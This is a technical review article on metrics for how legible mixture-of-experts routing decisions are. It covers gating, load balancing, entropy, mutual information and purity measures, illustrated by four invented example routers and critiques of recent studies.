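# Metrics for how legible a learned routing or gating decision is

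## What a router decides and what it means to understand the decision

A router, or gate, is a small learned component of a neural network that decides which parts of the network process each input. Routers are mainly used in mixture-of-experts models, where those parts are parallel sub-networks called experts. In a language model, the router usually sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few experts out of dozens or hundreds. This limits computation by letting the model have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek (2026) reports that its larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for a given token.

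Learned routing predates large language models. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation*, trace it to Jacobs and colleagues, who in the early 1990s paired several networks with a gate that learned to assign inputs among them. Early versions ran every expert on every input. Shazeer and colleagues later introduced the sparse form now in general use, in which only the highest-scoring experts run. Some researchers also hoped routing would make models easier to interpret, because a router leaves a record of which expert handled each input, and people should be able to read that record if each expert has a recognisable job. Measures of legibility are meant to test whether they can.

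### From scores to an output

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the standard computation. At a given layer the network represents the token as a vector x. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix with one row per expert, which yields a score sᵢ for each expert i. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If four experts have scores of 0.69, 0, 0 and 0, the exponentials are about 2, 1, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. If the top score rises to 4.57, the probabilities become 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The same expert ranks first in both cases, but by very different margins.

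Next comes top-k routing: the model keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and runs only those. Each selected expert Eᵢ transforms x, and the layer adds up the results, scaling each by a gate weight gᵢ:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts

Some models use the softmax probabilities unchanged as gate weights, and others rescale them so that the weights of the selected experts sum to one (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026, *Mixture-of-Experts*). If k is 2 and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the two weights are 0.5 and 0.3 without rescaling and 0.625 and 0.375 with it. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, select the experts first and apply the softmax only to their scores, which gives the same weights as rescaling. When k is 1, rescaling makes the weight exactly 1 even if another expert had almost the same probability, so measuring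 the router's confidence requires the original probabilities.

Some recent models do not use a softmax to score experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a sigmoid gate, which transforms each expert's score separately, and DeepSeek-V4 uses the square root of a softplus. These scores need not sum to one, so anyone using a measure that requires a probability distribution must first construct one from them.

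All this happens at every mixture-of-experts layer, so "the routing decision" for a token is a series of decisions, one per layer, and the same word can take different paths in different sentences. DeepSeek-V4's larger model has 61 layers. In each, one shared expert processes every token, and six more are chosen from a pool of 384, which allows about 4.3 trillion different sets of six. In the first three layers, this choice is not learned, because a fixed hash function maps the token's ID number to a set of experts.

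### Load balancing

Left alone, a router tends to collapse. Experts that do well early in training receive more tokens, learn faster from them and so attract still more, while the rest hardly train. Developers counter this with load balancing, a training pressure to keep each expert's load (its share of all routed tokens) about equal. The usual tool, and still the dominant one according to *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), is an extra term in the training loss:

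L = E Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the load of expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. L is 1 when loads and average probabilities are equal across experts, and it approaches E when the router sends every token to one expert with near certainty. The alternative is to add a bias to each expert's score, raising it for underused experts and lowering it for overused ones. In the Beam model, the bias affects only which experts are selected, and the gate weights come from the unbiased scores.

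A token may reach an expert partly because that expert had room, which does little to help a person understand the choice. How much this matters depends on how much text the developer balances the experts' load over. Falke and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia text in eight languages, in 98 configurations, and found that this scope mattered more than the balancing method. Balancing within a single passage forces closely related tokens to different experts, while balancing over 64 passages at once lets some experts handle only Thai as long as the other experts receive enough text in other languages.

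Balancing can also create patterns that look like a division of labour. In *Lit Up but Not Needed*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Kimi-VL, a model that handles images and text and applies a balancing bias when it runs. They counted 144 experts that the model used heavily for image tokens and almost never for text tokens. When they set the bias to zero, the count fell to 53, and any change in accuracy on their tests was within the noise.

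### Gates outside language models

Pavlitska and colleagues studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The networks divide their internal representation of the image into a grid, often three by three, and a gate sends each patch to two of eight convolutional experts. In *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026), the experts are whole object detectors, including one for daytime and one for nighttime. The gate in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (Hussamuddin and Fayyaz, 2026) weights seven experts to recognise emotion from text, speech and motion capture. It has no top-k step, so every expert runs, and the closest thing to a routing decision is which expert gets the largest weight.

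In models that take several kinds of input, the best description of the routing may change with depth. ElKady and colleagues examined a 48-layer model for audio, video and text. Through the first 28 layers, each kind of input went to nearly the same experts regardless of topic. In the later layers, the routing began to depend on topic as well.

### What legibility means

Legibility is how well a person with a usable description can predict which inputs go to which expert. This definition adapts an older test called simulatability. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) state the test in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, where an explanation is useful insofar as it lets someone predict a model's behaviour on inputs held back from the explanation. Lasy and colleagues apply the same test to routers, using written descriptions of experts as the explanations.

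A usable description of a router has to be one that a person can apply, and it has to be much shorter than the list of decisions it predicts. The router's own matrix predicts every decision perfectly, but nobody could apply it by hand or learn much from trying. A table of the vocabulary would predict every decision in DeepSeek-V4's hash layers, and a patient person could look tokens up in it, but no entry helps predict another.

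Legibility means being able to predict a routing decision in advance, which is different from tracing it after the fact. The object-detection paper defines interpretability as being able to attribute a detection to an individual expert and analyse how the experts' contributions vary with conditions. With a gate over whole detectors, attribution takes almost no extra work, since one can look up which detector found a pedestrian. But attribution alone does not let anyone predict which detector will dominate on the next image.

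Readers of a description should be tested on it, not just asked whether they find it clear. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data and found that users' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them forecast the model's output. The test should also include readers who have no description, because they may forecast well without one. Poché and colleagues used language models as readers, on test items balanced between a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, so that always giving the true answer would have scored 0.5. Readers with only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Readers can probably infer less from the names in routing, since "expert 17" means nothing until someone describes it, but they can still improve their score by guessing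 that a frequently used expert will be used again.

Legibility is easy to confuse with three neighbouring properties.

Concentration means that the router uses few experts. In Hussamuddin and Fayyaz's most extreme run, the expert with the largest weight was one of the same two, out of seven, on 99.1% of test samples. Anyone could predict that one of those two would have the largest weight, but would learn almost nothing about the inputs by doing so.

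Specialisation means that the experts differ, either in what they receive or in what they compute, and they can differ in one without differing in the other. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz let the text, speech and motion streams exchange information before the gate. In the run they display, the four emotions in their data were then spread over three different dominant experts. Accuracy hardly changed (67.8% against 66.5%, well within the variation between runs), and they conclude that the routing distinguished the inputs while the experts' outputs did not. This is more a suggestion than a finding, because the routing statistics come from three runs per condition and an accuracy gain of several points is still possible. Even experts that divide their inputs sharply could do so in a way that nobody can describe. Whether experts in language models specialise in topics, word types or something finer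 is a separate dispute.

An expert is causally important if removing it changes the model's output, and being selected does not guarantee this. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that a selected expert may produce a vector close to zero. Even an expert that makes a full-sized contribution can be dispensable, as Ge and colleagues showed by removing experts from Qwen3-VL, another model for images and text. They called an expert vision-exclusive if its share of image tokens was above average and more than ten times its share of text tokens. The 727 vision-exclusive experts received about a quarter of all image-token selections. Removing all of them, so that their tokens went to the next-best experts, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

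The researchers' most informative comparison was between two groups of experts that received similar shares of image tokens. Among the experts that image tokens used most, 344 were vision-exclusive and received 16.5% of image tokens, while 424 also served text and received 17.7%. Removing the 344 lowered scores by 0.7 points over eight tests. Removing the 424 lowered them by 31.5 points, and almost all of that loss remained when the researchers removed them only for text tokens. So "these experts receive image patches" can be an accurate and usable description of experts that the model barely needs. The 344 were not idle, since their outputs were of ordinary size, but other experts could evidently replace them.

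Published measures of routing fall into four families. Measures of concentration record how narrowly a router spreads its probability, or its traffic, over the experts. Measures of concept match compare the experts' inputs with categories people have already labelled. Measures of stability record whether the choice of experts stays the same when the wording or context changes. Measures of description quality score how accurately a reader predicts the routing from a written label. Only the last family tests legibility as defined above, and the others are proxies for it.

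### Four routers for comparison

An invented example small enough to check by hand makes it possible to try every measure on the same cases. The model has four experts and top-1 routing. The text is 800 tokens from four domains of 200 tokens each, and each domain divides into two micro-domains of 100:

- code: import statements and comments
- law: contract clauses and court citations
- medicine: dosages and symptoms
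- cookery: ingredient lists and oven instructions

Four routers distribute these tokens as follows.

| | Router T (topic) | Router S (split) | Router H (hash) | Router C (collapsed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | all code | import statements, contract clauses | 50 tokens from each domain | all 800 tokens |
| Expert 2 | all law | court citations, dosages | 50 tokens from each domain | nothing |
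| Expert 3 | all medicine | symptoms, ingredient lists | 50 tokens from each domain | nothing |
| Expert 4 | all cookery | oven instructions, comments | 50 tokens from each domain | nothing |

People tend to imagine something like Router T when they hear the word "expert". Falke and colleagues built a similar router as a reference, reserving four of 32 experts for each of their eight languages. Applying this rule to every token gave worse results than learned routing. The best version applied it only to the half or so of tokens most typical of their language and let the router place the rest, such as digits and punctuation.

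Router S gives each expert two micro-domains from different domains, so every domain is divided between two experts. The pairings look arbitrary, but Lasy and colleagues report real ones that are just as odd. For example, one expert in a language model responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs.

Router H assigns each word to an expert by a hash, as DeepSeek-V4's first layers do, so a given word always goes to the same expert. The hash spreads the words evenly, so each expert receives 25 tokens from every micro-domain. Router C has collapsed.

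A person could learn Router T from four words and Router S from eight short phrases. Learning Router H would require a list of the whole vocabulary. One sentence describes Router C and is always right, but it does not distinguish one input from another.

The routers also differ in how much probability they give the chosen expert. For every token, Routers T and S, which follow the subject matter, give the chosen expert 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. Routers H and C, which ignore the subject matter, give the chosen expert 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. A pure hash would have no probabilities, so Router H is best thought of as a learned router that has settled on an arbitrary division of the vocabulary.

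## How concentrated the routing is: entropy and sparsity

Measures of concentration are the easiest measures of routing to compute, because they need only the router's probabilities or a count of the experts it chose, without labelled text or human readers. Most are versions of entropy, which measures how evenly a total divides among options. Researchers compute entropy for single inputs, where a low value can be a good sign, and for whole bodies of text, where a low value can be a bad one.

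### Gate entropy and load entropy

Gate entropy describes the probabilities pᵢ that a router gives its N experts for one input:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one expert has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log N, when all N experts have equal probability. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. For 32 experts the maximum is 5 bits, or 3.47 nats. *REMIND* (2026), which presents a model for medical data, uses the figure in nats.

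In the running example, Router T's top probability of 0.4 contributes 0.53 bits and each of the three 0.2s contributes 0.46, so its gate entropy is 1.92 bits out of a possible 2. Router S has the same entropy. Routers H and C, which assign probability 0.97 to the chosen expert, have a gate entropy of 0.24 bits.

Load entropy applies the same formula to the loads fᵢ, the shares of all tokens that the experts receive:

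H(f) = −Σ fᵢ log fᵢ

Routers T, S and H have equal loads, so their load entropy is 2 bits. For the collapsed Router C it is 0.

Dividing either entropy by log N normalises it to a range of 0 to 1, which makes it easier to compare models with different numbers of experts. The normalised gate entropy is 0.96 for Routers T and S and 0.12 for Routers H and C.

Exponentiating an entropy gives the effective number of experts (2 to the power H for bits, e to the power H for nats), which is the number of equally weighted experts that would have the same entropy. The effective number per token is 3.8 for Routers T and S and 1.2 for the other two. The result depends on whether one averages over tokens before or after exponentiating. If one token has an entropy of 0 bits and another has 2 bits, their effective numbers are 1 and 4, which average 2.5, but their average entropy of 1 bit gives an effective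 number of 2. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz average the effective numbers and report 1.53 out of seven experts for their most extreme run. Exponentiating that run's average entropy would have given 1.35.

*EntropyMoE* (2026) also reports an effective number of experts, but computes it from the share of inputs assigned to each one. This number measures how evenly the load is spread across experts, so it isn't comparable with the per-input figure from Hussamuddin and Fayyaz.

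### One name, opposite readings

Researchers use the name "routing entropy" for both quantities. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts*, use it for gate entropy. Their router has a parameter that multiplies every expert's score. When the parameter is zero, all experts have equal probability, and as it increases, the entropy falls until one expert has almost all the probability. They interpret low entropy for a token as a sign that the router is confident, and high entropy as a sign that the token is ambiguous.

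Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, use the same name for normalised load entropy. They trained small models to memorise an invented phone book and used the measure to check that a type of router that uses fewer resources still spread its tokens over the experts. They treat a high value as healthy and 0 as collapse onto one expert. Their models could not have scored 0, because each token went to four different experts out of 192 and so no expert could receive more than a quarter of the selections. Even a router that always chose the same four would have scored 0.26. In general, load entropy under top-k routing cannot fall below log k before normalisation.

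Load entropy depends on the text it is measured on, so a low value is not always a bad sign. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) computes it separately for each language. A low value then means that the language uses few experts, which would suggest specialisation if other languages used different ones. Router T, for example, has a load entropy of 0 on code alone and 2 bits on the whole text.

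*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses the same name for a third quantity, the entropy of a token's whole path through the layers. With 24 layers and 16 experts in each, about 10²⁹ paths are possible. Over 7.18 million tokens, the two models compared had path entropies of 21.14 and 22.20 bits. The sample size probably lowers both figures, because entropy measured on that many tokens cannot exceed 22.8 bits, even if every token takes a different path.

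The confusion can occur within a single paper. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz compute gate entropy for each test sample and describe zero as total collapse onto one expert, whereas *REMIND* describes the same quantity near zero as high certainty. Router H has a gate entropy near zero and uses all four experts equally, so low gate entropy cannot establish collapse. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz's good evidence of collapse comes instead from counting which expert had the largest weight. In their most extreme run, three of the seven experts never had the largest weight.

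Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, keep the two levels apart. They turn normalised entropy h into a usage score:

U = (Nʰ − 1) / (N − 1)

Nʰ is the effective number of experts, so U is 0% when one expert has all the weight and 100% when all have equal weight. Local usage is the average of U over individual inputs, while global usage is U computed once from the weights averaged over all inputs.

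Routers T and S have a local usage of 93% and a global usage of 100%. Router H has a local usage of 6% and a global usage of 100%, and Router C has 6% for both. Router C's global usage is above zero even though three of its experts receive no tokens, because the measure counts the small probabilities that the router assigns to those experts.

Veselý and Jitaru tested small networks with up to 32 experts on two image tasks and two tabular tasks. They combined the weights from several routers. When they used a geometric mean, predictions on the tabular tasks came close to relying on one expert each, but usage over the whole dataset remained broad, as it does for Router H. They also tested networks with no router, in which every expert always had equal weight, so local usage was 100% by construction. These networks predicted worse than those with learned routing on all four tasks.

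The usage scores describe how the weight is distributed, which can differ greatly from how many experts run. For example, Router T runs one expert per token, although its effective number of experts per token is 3.8.

### How loads vary from layer to layer

Another common measure of uneven loads is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It adds up the differences between the loads of every pair of experts, counting each pair in both orders:

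G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |fᵢ − fⱼ| / 2N

It is 0 when all loads are equal and 1 − 1/N when one expert receives everything, or 0.75 for Router C. Some researchers prefer the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the loads divided by their mean, which is 1.73 for Router C. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, report 0.257 for a language model with 64 experts per layer and standard load balancing.

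In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) measured how routing concentration changes with depth in language models with eight layers of 1,024 very small experts each. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.56 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, and the top expert's average probability fell from 0.29 to 0.09. Only three of the 8,192 experts were never active. Concentration also fell with depth in a second version of the architecture. The researchers conclude that early layers route selectively while late ones spread tokens nearly uniformly.

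That conclusion combines two findings. The Gini coefficients show that the last layer distributes its traffic more equally, and the probabilities show that its routing is less concentrated for each token. Either could have happened without the other. Ternovtsii and Bilak also report a "routing entropy" of 4.92 nats for the last layer, which they describe as approaching the maximum of 6.93. This is evidently gate entropy, since loads with a Gini coefficient of 0.29 would have an entropy much closer to the maximum. It corresponds to about 137 effective experts out of 1,024, so the router still gives most experts little weight for any given token.

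These models have at most 84 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia text, so the trend may not hold in large models. The trend also doesn't show which layers are easier to understand. A high Gini coefficient in the first layer could mean that a few experts handle either very common words, which would be easy to describe, or a mix of unrelated words.

### Why a hash router looks ideal

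A decisive router with balanced loads has low gate entropy and high load entropy, and it is tempting to combine the two into one score. Mutual information does this. It measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the expert:

I(input; expert) = Σₓ P(x) Σₑ P(e|x) log [P(e|x) / P(e)]

Here P(x) is the share of inputs equal to x, P(e|x) is the probability that x goes to expert e, and P(e) is the share of all inputs that go to e. The logarithm of the ratio is log P(e|x) − log P(e). Averaging P(e|x) over the inputs gives P(e), so the expression splits in two:

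I(input; expert) = −Σₑ P(e) log P(e) − Σₓ P(x) [−Σₑ P(e|x) log P(e|x)]

The first term is the load entropy. The second is the average entropy of the choice given the input.

In ordinary top-1 routing, the input determines the expert, so P(e|x) is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. The second term is therefore zero, and the mutual information equals the load entropy. Any router with equal loads gets the maximum score, log N, whatever rule it follows. Routers T, S and H all score 2 bits, and Router C scores 0. The same reasoning applies to top-k routing if each set of k experts counts as a single option.

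*DBES* (2026), a benchmark for expert specialisation, applies this decomposition to sequences of routing choices and notes that the second term vanishes as the router becomes deterministic. The remaining entropy is an upper bound on the mutual information, because the second term can only reduce the total, but the paper calls it a lower bound.

We can instead treat the router as drawing an expert at random according to its probabilities. The second term then becomes the average gate entropy. Router T, which follows topics, scores 2 − 1.92 = 0.08 bits, and Router H, which is arbitrary, now scores more than twenty times as high, at 2 − 0.24 = 1.76 bits.

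Molodtsov and colleagues use a close relative of this score as a proxy for specialisation. It replaces ordinary entropy with collision entropy, which depends on the sum of the squared probabilities. They prove that when loads are equal, the score is

log (N × average of Σ pᵢ²)

This score rises whenever the router becomes more decisive. It is 0.16 bits for Router T and 1.91 bits for Router H. Molodtsov and colleagues take a higher score to mean that the experts cover different parts of the input space. Router H's experts do, but each part is an arbitrary list of words.

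Deylam Salehi (2026), in *Expert Routing for Communication-Efficient MoE via Finite Expert Banks*, treats the gate as a noisy communication channel and mutual information as its rate, then traces how accuracy changes with that rate for a set of networks that recognise handwritten digits. This is a more suitable use of mutual information, because an engineer who wants to limit communication doesn't need to know whether a person could describe what the bits encode.

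| | Router T | Router S | Router H | Router C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate entropy (bits) | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Load entropy (bits) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Local usage | 93% | 93% | 6% | 6% |
| Global usage | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Gini coefficient of loads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Information, top expert always chosen (bits) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Information, expert drawn at random (bits) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.76 | 0 |

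Router H is the hardest of the four to describe, yet it looks ideal by these measures because it is decisive, balanced and highly informative about its input. Routers T and S score the same in every row, although T has the shorter description. The measures can detect Router C's collapse, but they cannot rank the other three by legibility because their formulas ignore what the tokens are.

### Sparser routing and interpretability

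The sparsity ratio is the number of experts that run for an input divided by the number available. Confusingly, a smaller ratio means sparser routing. Wong and colleagues list configurations for models from 2024 and 2025 that give ratios of 0.25 for Mixtral 8x22B, 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.008 for Llama 4 Maverick. Developers fix the ratio before training, so it doesn't show what a router has learned. All four routers in the running example have a ratio of 0.25.

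Some researchers nevertheless argue that sparser models are easier to interpret. They start from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. They reason that an expert that handles only some of the inputs has fewer features to store, so those features need to overlap less.

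Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this on toy networks that compress and then reconstruct a list of artificial features. They compared a network without experts to networks of the same total size with 4, 10 and 20 experts, and found less superposition as the number of experts rose. These networks ran one, two and five experts respectively, giving sparsity ratios of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25. Since the ratio was almost constant, the experiment shows an effect of having more and smaller experts. In a separate experiment, they lowered the ratio from 1 to a half and a third, and features generally overlapped less, but those networks had only two or three features to store. The researchers say it is uncertain whether their results transfer to real models.

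Herbst and colleagues looked for the effect in 12 language models, six with experts and six without (dense models). Their method, k-sparse probing, tests how many neurons are needed to detect a concept. Here k is the number of neurons, not the k in top-k routing. They used 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and the surface form of text, such as whether a token is a verb or part of an import statement. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. They picked the k neurons whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone, and measured its F1 score on unseen tokens. If the classifier does well with k equal to 1, a single neuron tracks the concept.

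Probes on experts beat probes on dense models in all four groups of concepts, and the gap was widest for single neurons. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B, so extra parameters are unlikely to explain the advantage. Among the expert models, Mixtral-8x7B, whose ratio of active to total experts is 0.25, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose ratio is about 0.06. Herbst and colleagues infer that neurons become easier to interpret as routing becomes sparser.

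However, the procedure favours models with experts, especially the sparser models. The researchers probed each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it, so, as they acknowledge, the router had already done some of the sorting. This selection can also unbalance the examples. If 90% of the tokens reaching an expert are positive, a classifier that always predicts positive has an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample.

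Herbst and colleagues then kept the best result for each concept. This was the best of 32 layers in OLMo-7B, 256 experts in Mixtral, 1,024 experts in OLMoE and 6,144 experts in Qwen3. Sparser routing also leaves fewer tokens per expert. With equal loads, each Mixtral expert would have received about 1,250 of the 5,000 tokens and each Qwen3 expert about 310, and a quarter of each expert's tokens served as test data. Taking the best of more probes, each with a smaller test set, raises the chance of a high score by luck.

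Mixtral and Qwen3 also differ in more than sparsity. They come from different developers, Mixtral's experts are almost 19 times as wide, and the researchers ran Mixtral at reduced numerical precision. A fair test would compare otherwise identical models trained at several sparsity ratios. For now, there is fairly good evidence that experts contain cleaner neurons than dense layers, but only weak evidence of a steady trend with sparsity.

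Even a firm trend would concern the neurons inside experts, which operate after the router has chosen. An expert could have a neuron that responds only to import statements and still receive a mix of tokens that nobody could describe. Sparser models also have more possible routing choices for a person to predict. Mixtral's router chooses one of 28 possible pairs of experts at each layer, while Qwen3's chooses one of about 1.4 trillion sets of eight.

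## How far experts match labelled domains: mutual information and purity

Researchers label text with domains, such as code or law, and check how closely the routing of tokens to experts follows those labels. They start from a table of token counts with a row for each expert and a column for each domain. The measures below summarise this table differently, which matters when a model runs several experts per token or when domain sizes and expert loads are unequal.

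### Mutual information with a label

The mutual information between expert and label is the amount by which knowing a token's expert reduces uncertainty about its domain:

I(E; D) = Σ p(e, d) log [p(e, d) / (p(e) p(d))], summed over all experts e and domains d

Here p(e, d) is the share of all routed tokens that come from domain d and go to expert e, p(e) is the expert's load, and p(d) is the domain's share of the text. Mutual information also equals H(D) − H(D|E), the uncertainty about the domain minus the uncertainty that remains after the expert is known.

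The running example has four equal domains, so the uncertainty about the domain is 2 bits. Under Router T, knowing the expert is enough to identify the domain, so the mutual information is 2 bits. Under Router S, knowing the expert narrows the domain to two equally likely options, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. Routers H and C score 0 because knowing the expert doesn't help identify the domain. Routers T, S and H all have equal loads, so balanced loads don't show that experts lack specialities.

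The maximum depends on the number and sizes of the domains, so researchers usually normalise. One option is to divide by H(D), so that a value of 0.15 means knowing the expert removes 15% of the uncertainty about the domain. *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a symmetric version, 2I / (H(D) + H(E)). Both give 1 for Router T and 0.5 for Router S, but they differ when experts outnumber domains. If there were eight equal domains, each with its own four equally used experts, dividing by H(D) would give 1 and the symmetric version would give 0.75, because the choice among a domain's four experts increases H(E) without giving any more information about the domain.

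Mutual information estimated from a limited sample is above zero even when routing and labels are unrelated. *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* therefore compares the measured value with the value obtained after shuffling expert assignments while keeping each expert's load the same.

Top-k routing assigns each token several experts, which complicates the count. One can use only the top-scoring expert or count every selection separately, but both can miss information. Suppose a model runs two of its four experts for each token. Code tokens go to experts 1 and 2 or to experts 3 and 4, and law tokens go to experts 1 and 3 or to experts 2 and 4, with all four pairs equally common. Every expert receives as much code as law, so counting selections separately gives 0 bits. But each pair occurs in only one domain, so treating each pair as a single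 option gives the full 1 bit. This approach becomes impractical in large models, which have trillions of possible sets of experts.

*A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by adding up the router's probabilities instead of counting selections. The result depends on both how concentrated those probabilities are and how well the routing matches the labels. Router T would score only 0.08 bits and Router S 0.03, because both spread their probability widely.

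### Purity and preference ratios

Falke and colleagues define routing purity as the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common domain, averaged over the N experts:

Purity = (1/N) Σₑ max p(d|e), taking the maximum over domains d

Purity is 1 for Router T, 0.5 for Router S and 0.25 for Routers H and C, excluding C's unused experts. Purity is easier to explain than mutual information, but it does not correct for domain size. If 70% of the text were code, a router that ignored the subject matter would have a purity of 0.7. With domains of equal size, such a router scores one divided by the number of domains. Falke and colleagues give the minimum as one divided by the number of experts, which is too low when there are more experts than domains.

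Purity also gives a rarely used expert as much weight as a heavily used one. Suppose one expert in the running example received 770 of the 800 tokens, and the other three received ten tokens each, one from code, one from law and one from medicine. Purity would be 0.81, because those three experts would score 1 and the heavily used one 0.26. Mutual information would be only 0.08 bits, because it weights experts by load.

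Under top-k routing, each expert selection counts as a separate token in the purity calculation. If a model runs four of its 32 experts for each token, at most eight domains can have their own experts, so purity cannot reach 1 when there are more than eight domains.

The preference ratio corrects for domain size by comparing a domain's share of an expert's tokens with its share of the whole text:

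r(e, d) = p(d|e) / p(d)

A ratio of 1 means that the domain is as common among the expert's tokens as among all routed tokens. Router T's ratios are 4 for an expert's own domain and 0 for the others. Router S's ratios are 2 and 0, and the experts that Routers H and C use have a ratio of 1 for every domain. Mutual information is the average logarithm of this ratio over all routed tokens.

Two experts with the same mix of domains have the same ratios even if one receives far more tokens, because p(d|e) is a share of the expert's own tokens. But the highest possible ratio depends on the domain's size and the expert's load. A domain that makes up half the text cannot have a ratio above 2, and an expert that receives one token in eight cannot have a ratio above 8, even if it receives every token from a rare domain.

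### Divergence from the layer's average

The Jensen-Shannon divergence starts from the domains instead of the experts. Let P be the distribution of one domain's tokens over the experts, A the average distribution for the whole layer, and M the midpoint (P + A) / 2. Then

JSD(P, A) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ A log(A/M), summed over experts

The divergence is 0 if the domain uses the experts in the same proportions as the text as a whole, and it is at most 1 bit. In the running example, it is 0.55 bits for each of Router T's domains and 0.31 bits for each of Router S's. Router T's values are below 1 because the text as a whole includes the domain itself. For the same reason, a large domain tends to have a lower divergence than a small one.

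With top-k routing, one first divides each domain's selection counts by their total so that the resulting shares add up to one. An expert with the same share of selections in every domain contributes nothing, because its share is the same in P and A.

*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* also uses the divergence to compare two languages directly, and *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) uses it to compare the tokens that two experts receive. The score for one pair of domains can overstate how well a router separates domains overall. Router S scores the full 1 bit for code against medicine, which share no expert, but 0.5 bits for code against law, which share one.

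| | Router T | Router S | Router H | Router C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with domain (bits) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information divided by H(D) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Routing purity | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Preference ratios | 4 or 0 | 2 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Divergence from layer's average (bits) | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

Router H, which looked ideal when measured by concentration, now scores no better than the collapsed Router C. Router S's score is half of Router T's or slightly more than half, although finer labels would narrow the gap.

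### A test with a known right answer

Low purity on ordinary text is hard to interpret, because the router may have failed to find the domains, or the labels may not match the distinctions that are useful to the model. Falke and colleagues built the MoE Routing Testbed to distinguish these cases. It combines text whose domains are easy to separate with a reference router that routes by domain.

They chose Wikipedia articles in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, with an equal share of text from each. These languages use different scripts, so a single token often reveals its language. They decided against artificial data, which has clean domains but isn't natural language, collections of labelled documents, which are too small to train on, and a typical training mixture, which has no agreed domains. The main models had one mixture-of-experts layer with top-4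 routing and 32 experts, which is four experts per language.

Some tokens, such as digits, punctuation and names, occur in every language. To separate them from the rest, the researchers trained a classifier to guess a token's language without seeing its neighbours, which would have revealed the language of even a comma. The classifier was right 79% of the time. The researchers treated tokens it classified correctly and confidently as domain-specific, and the others as generic. The reference router restricted domain-specific tokens to their language's four experts and let generic tokens go to any of the 32.

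This router did worse than learned routing when every token had to go to its language's experts, and did best when only about half had to. The researchers had expected forced assignment to raise the loss (the error in predicting unseen text), because a generic token has no natural domain, so assigning it by language is arbitrary. A digit in a Thai article would go to different experts from the same digit in a German one, so each group of experts would presumably have to learn digits separately, from a fraction of the examples.

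With about half the tokens treated as domain-specific, the reference router beat all 98 configurations of learned routing, which combined four balancing methods with different scopes and strengths. The comparison with the reference shows that dividing the text by language helps the model, so a learned router with low purity is missing a useful division. However, the reference is only the best router tested, and a better one might divide the text differently.

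Falke and colleagues measured purity only on the domain-specific tokens. They paired it with expert utilisation, Σ min(fᵢ, 1/N), where fᵢ is expert i's share of the load and N is the number of experts. Utilisation is 1 when loads are equal and falls when some experts are idle. Configurations that scored higher on the two measures combined tended to have lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

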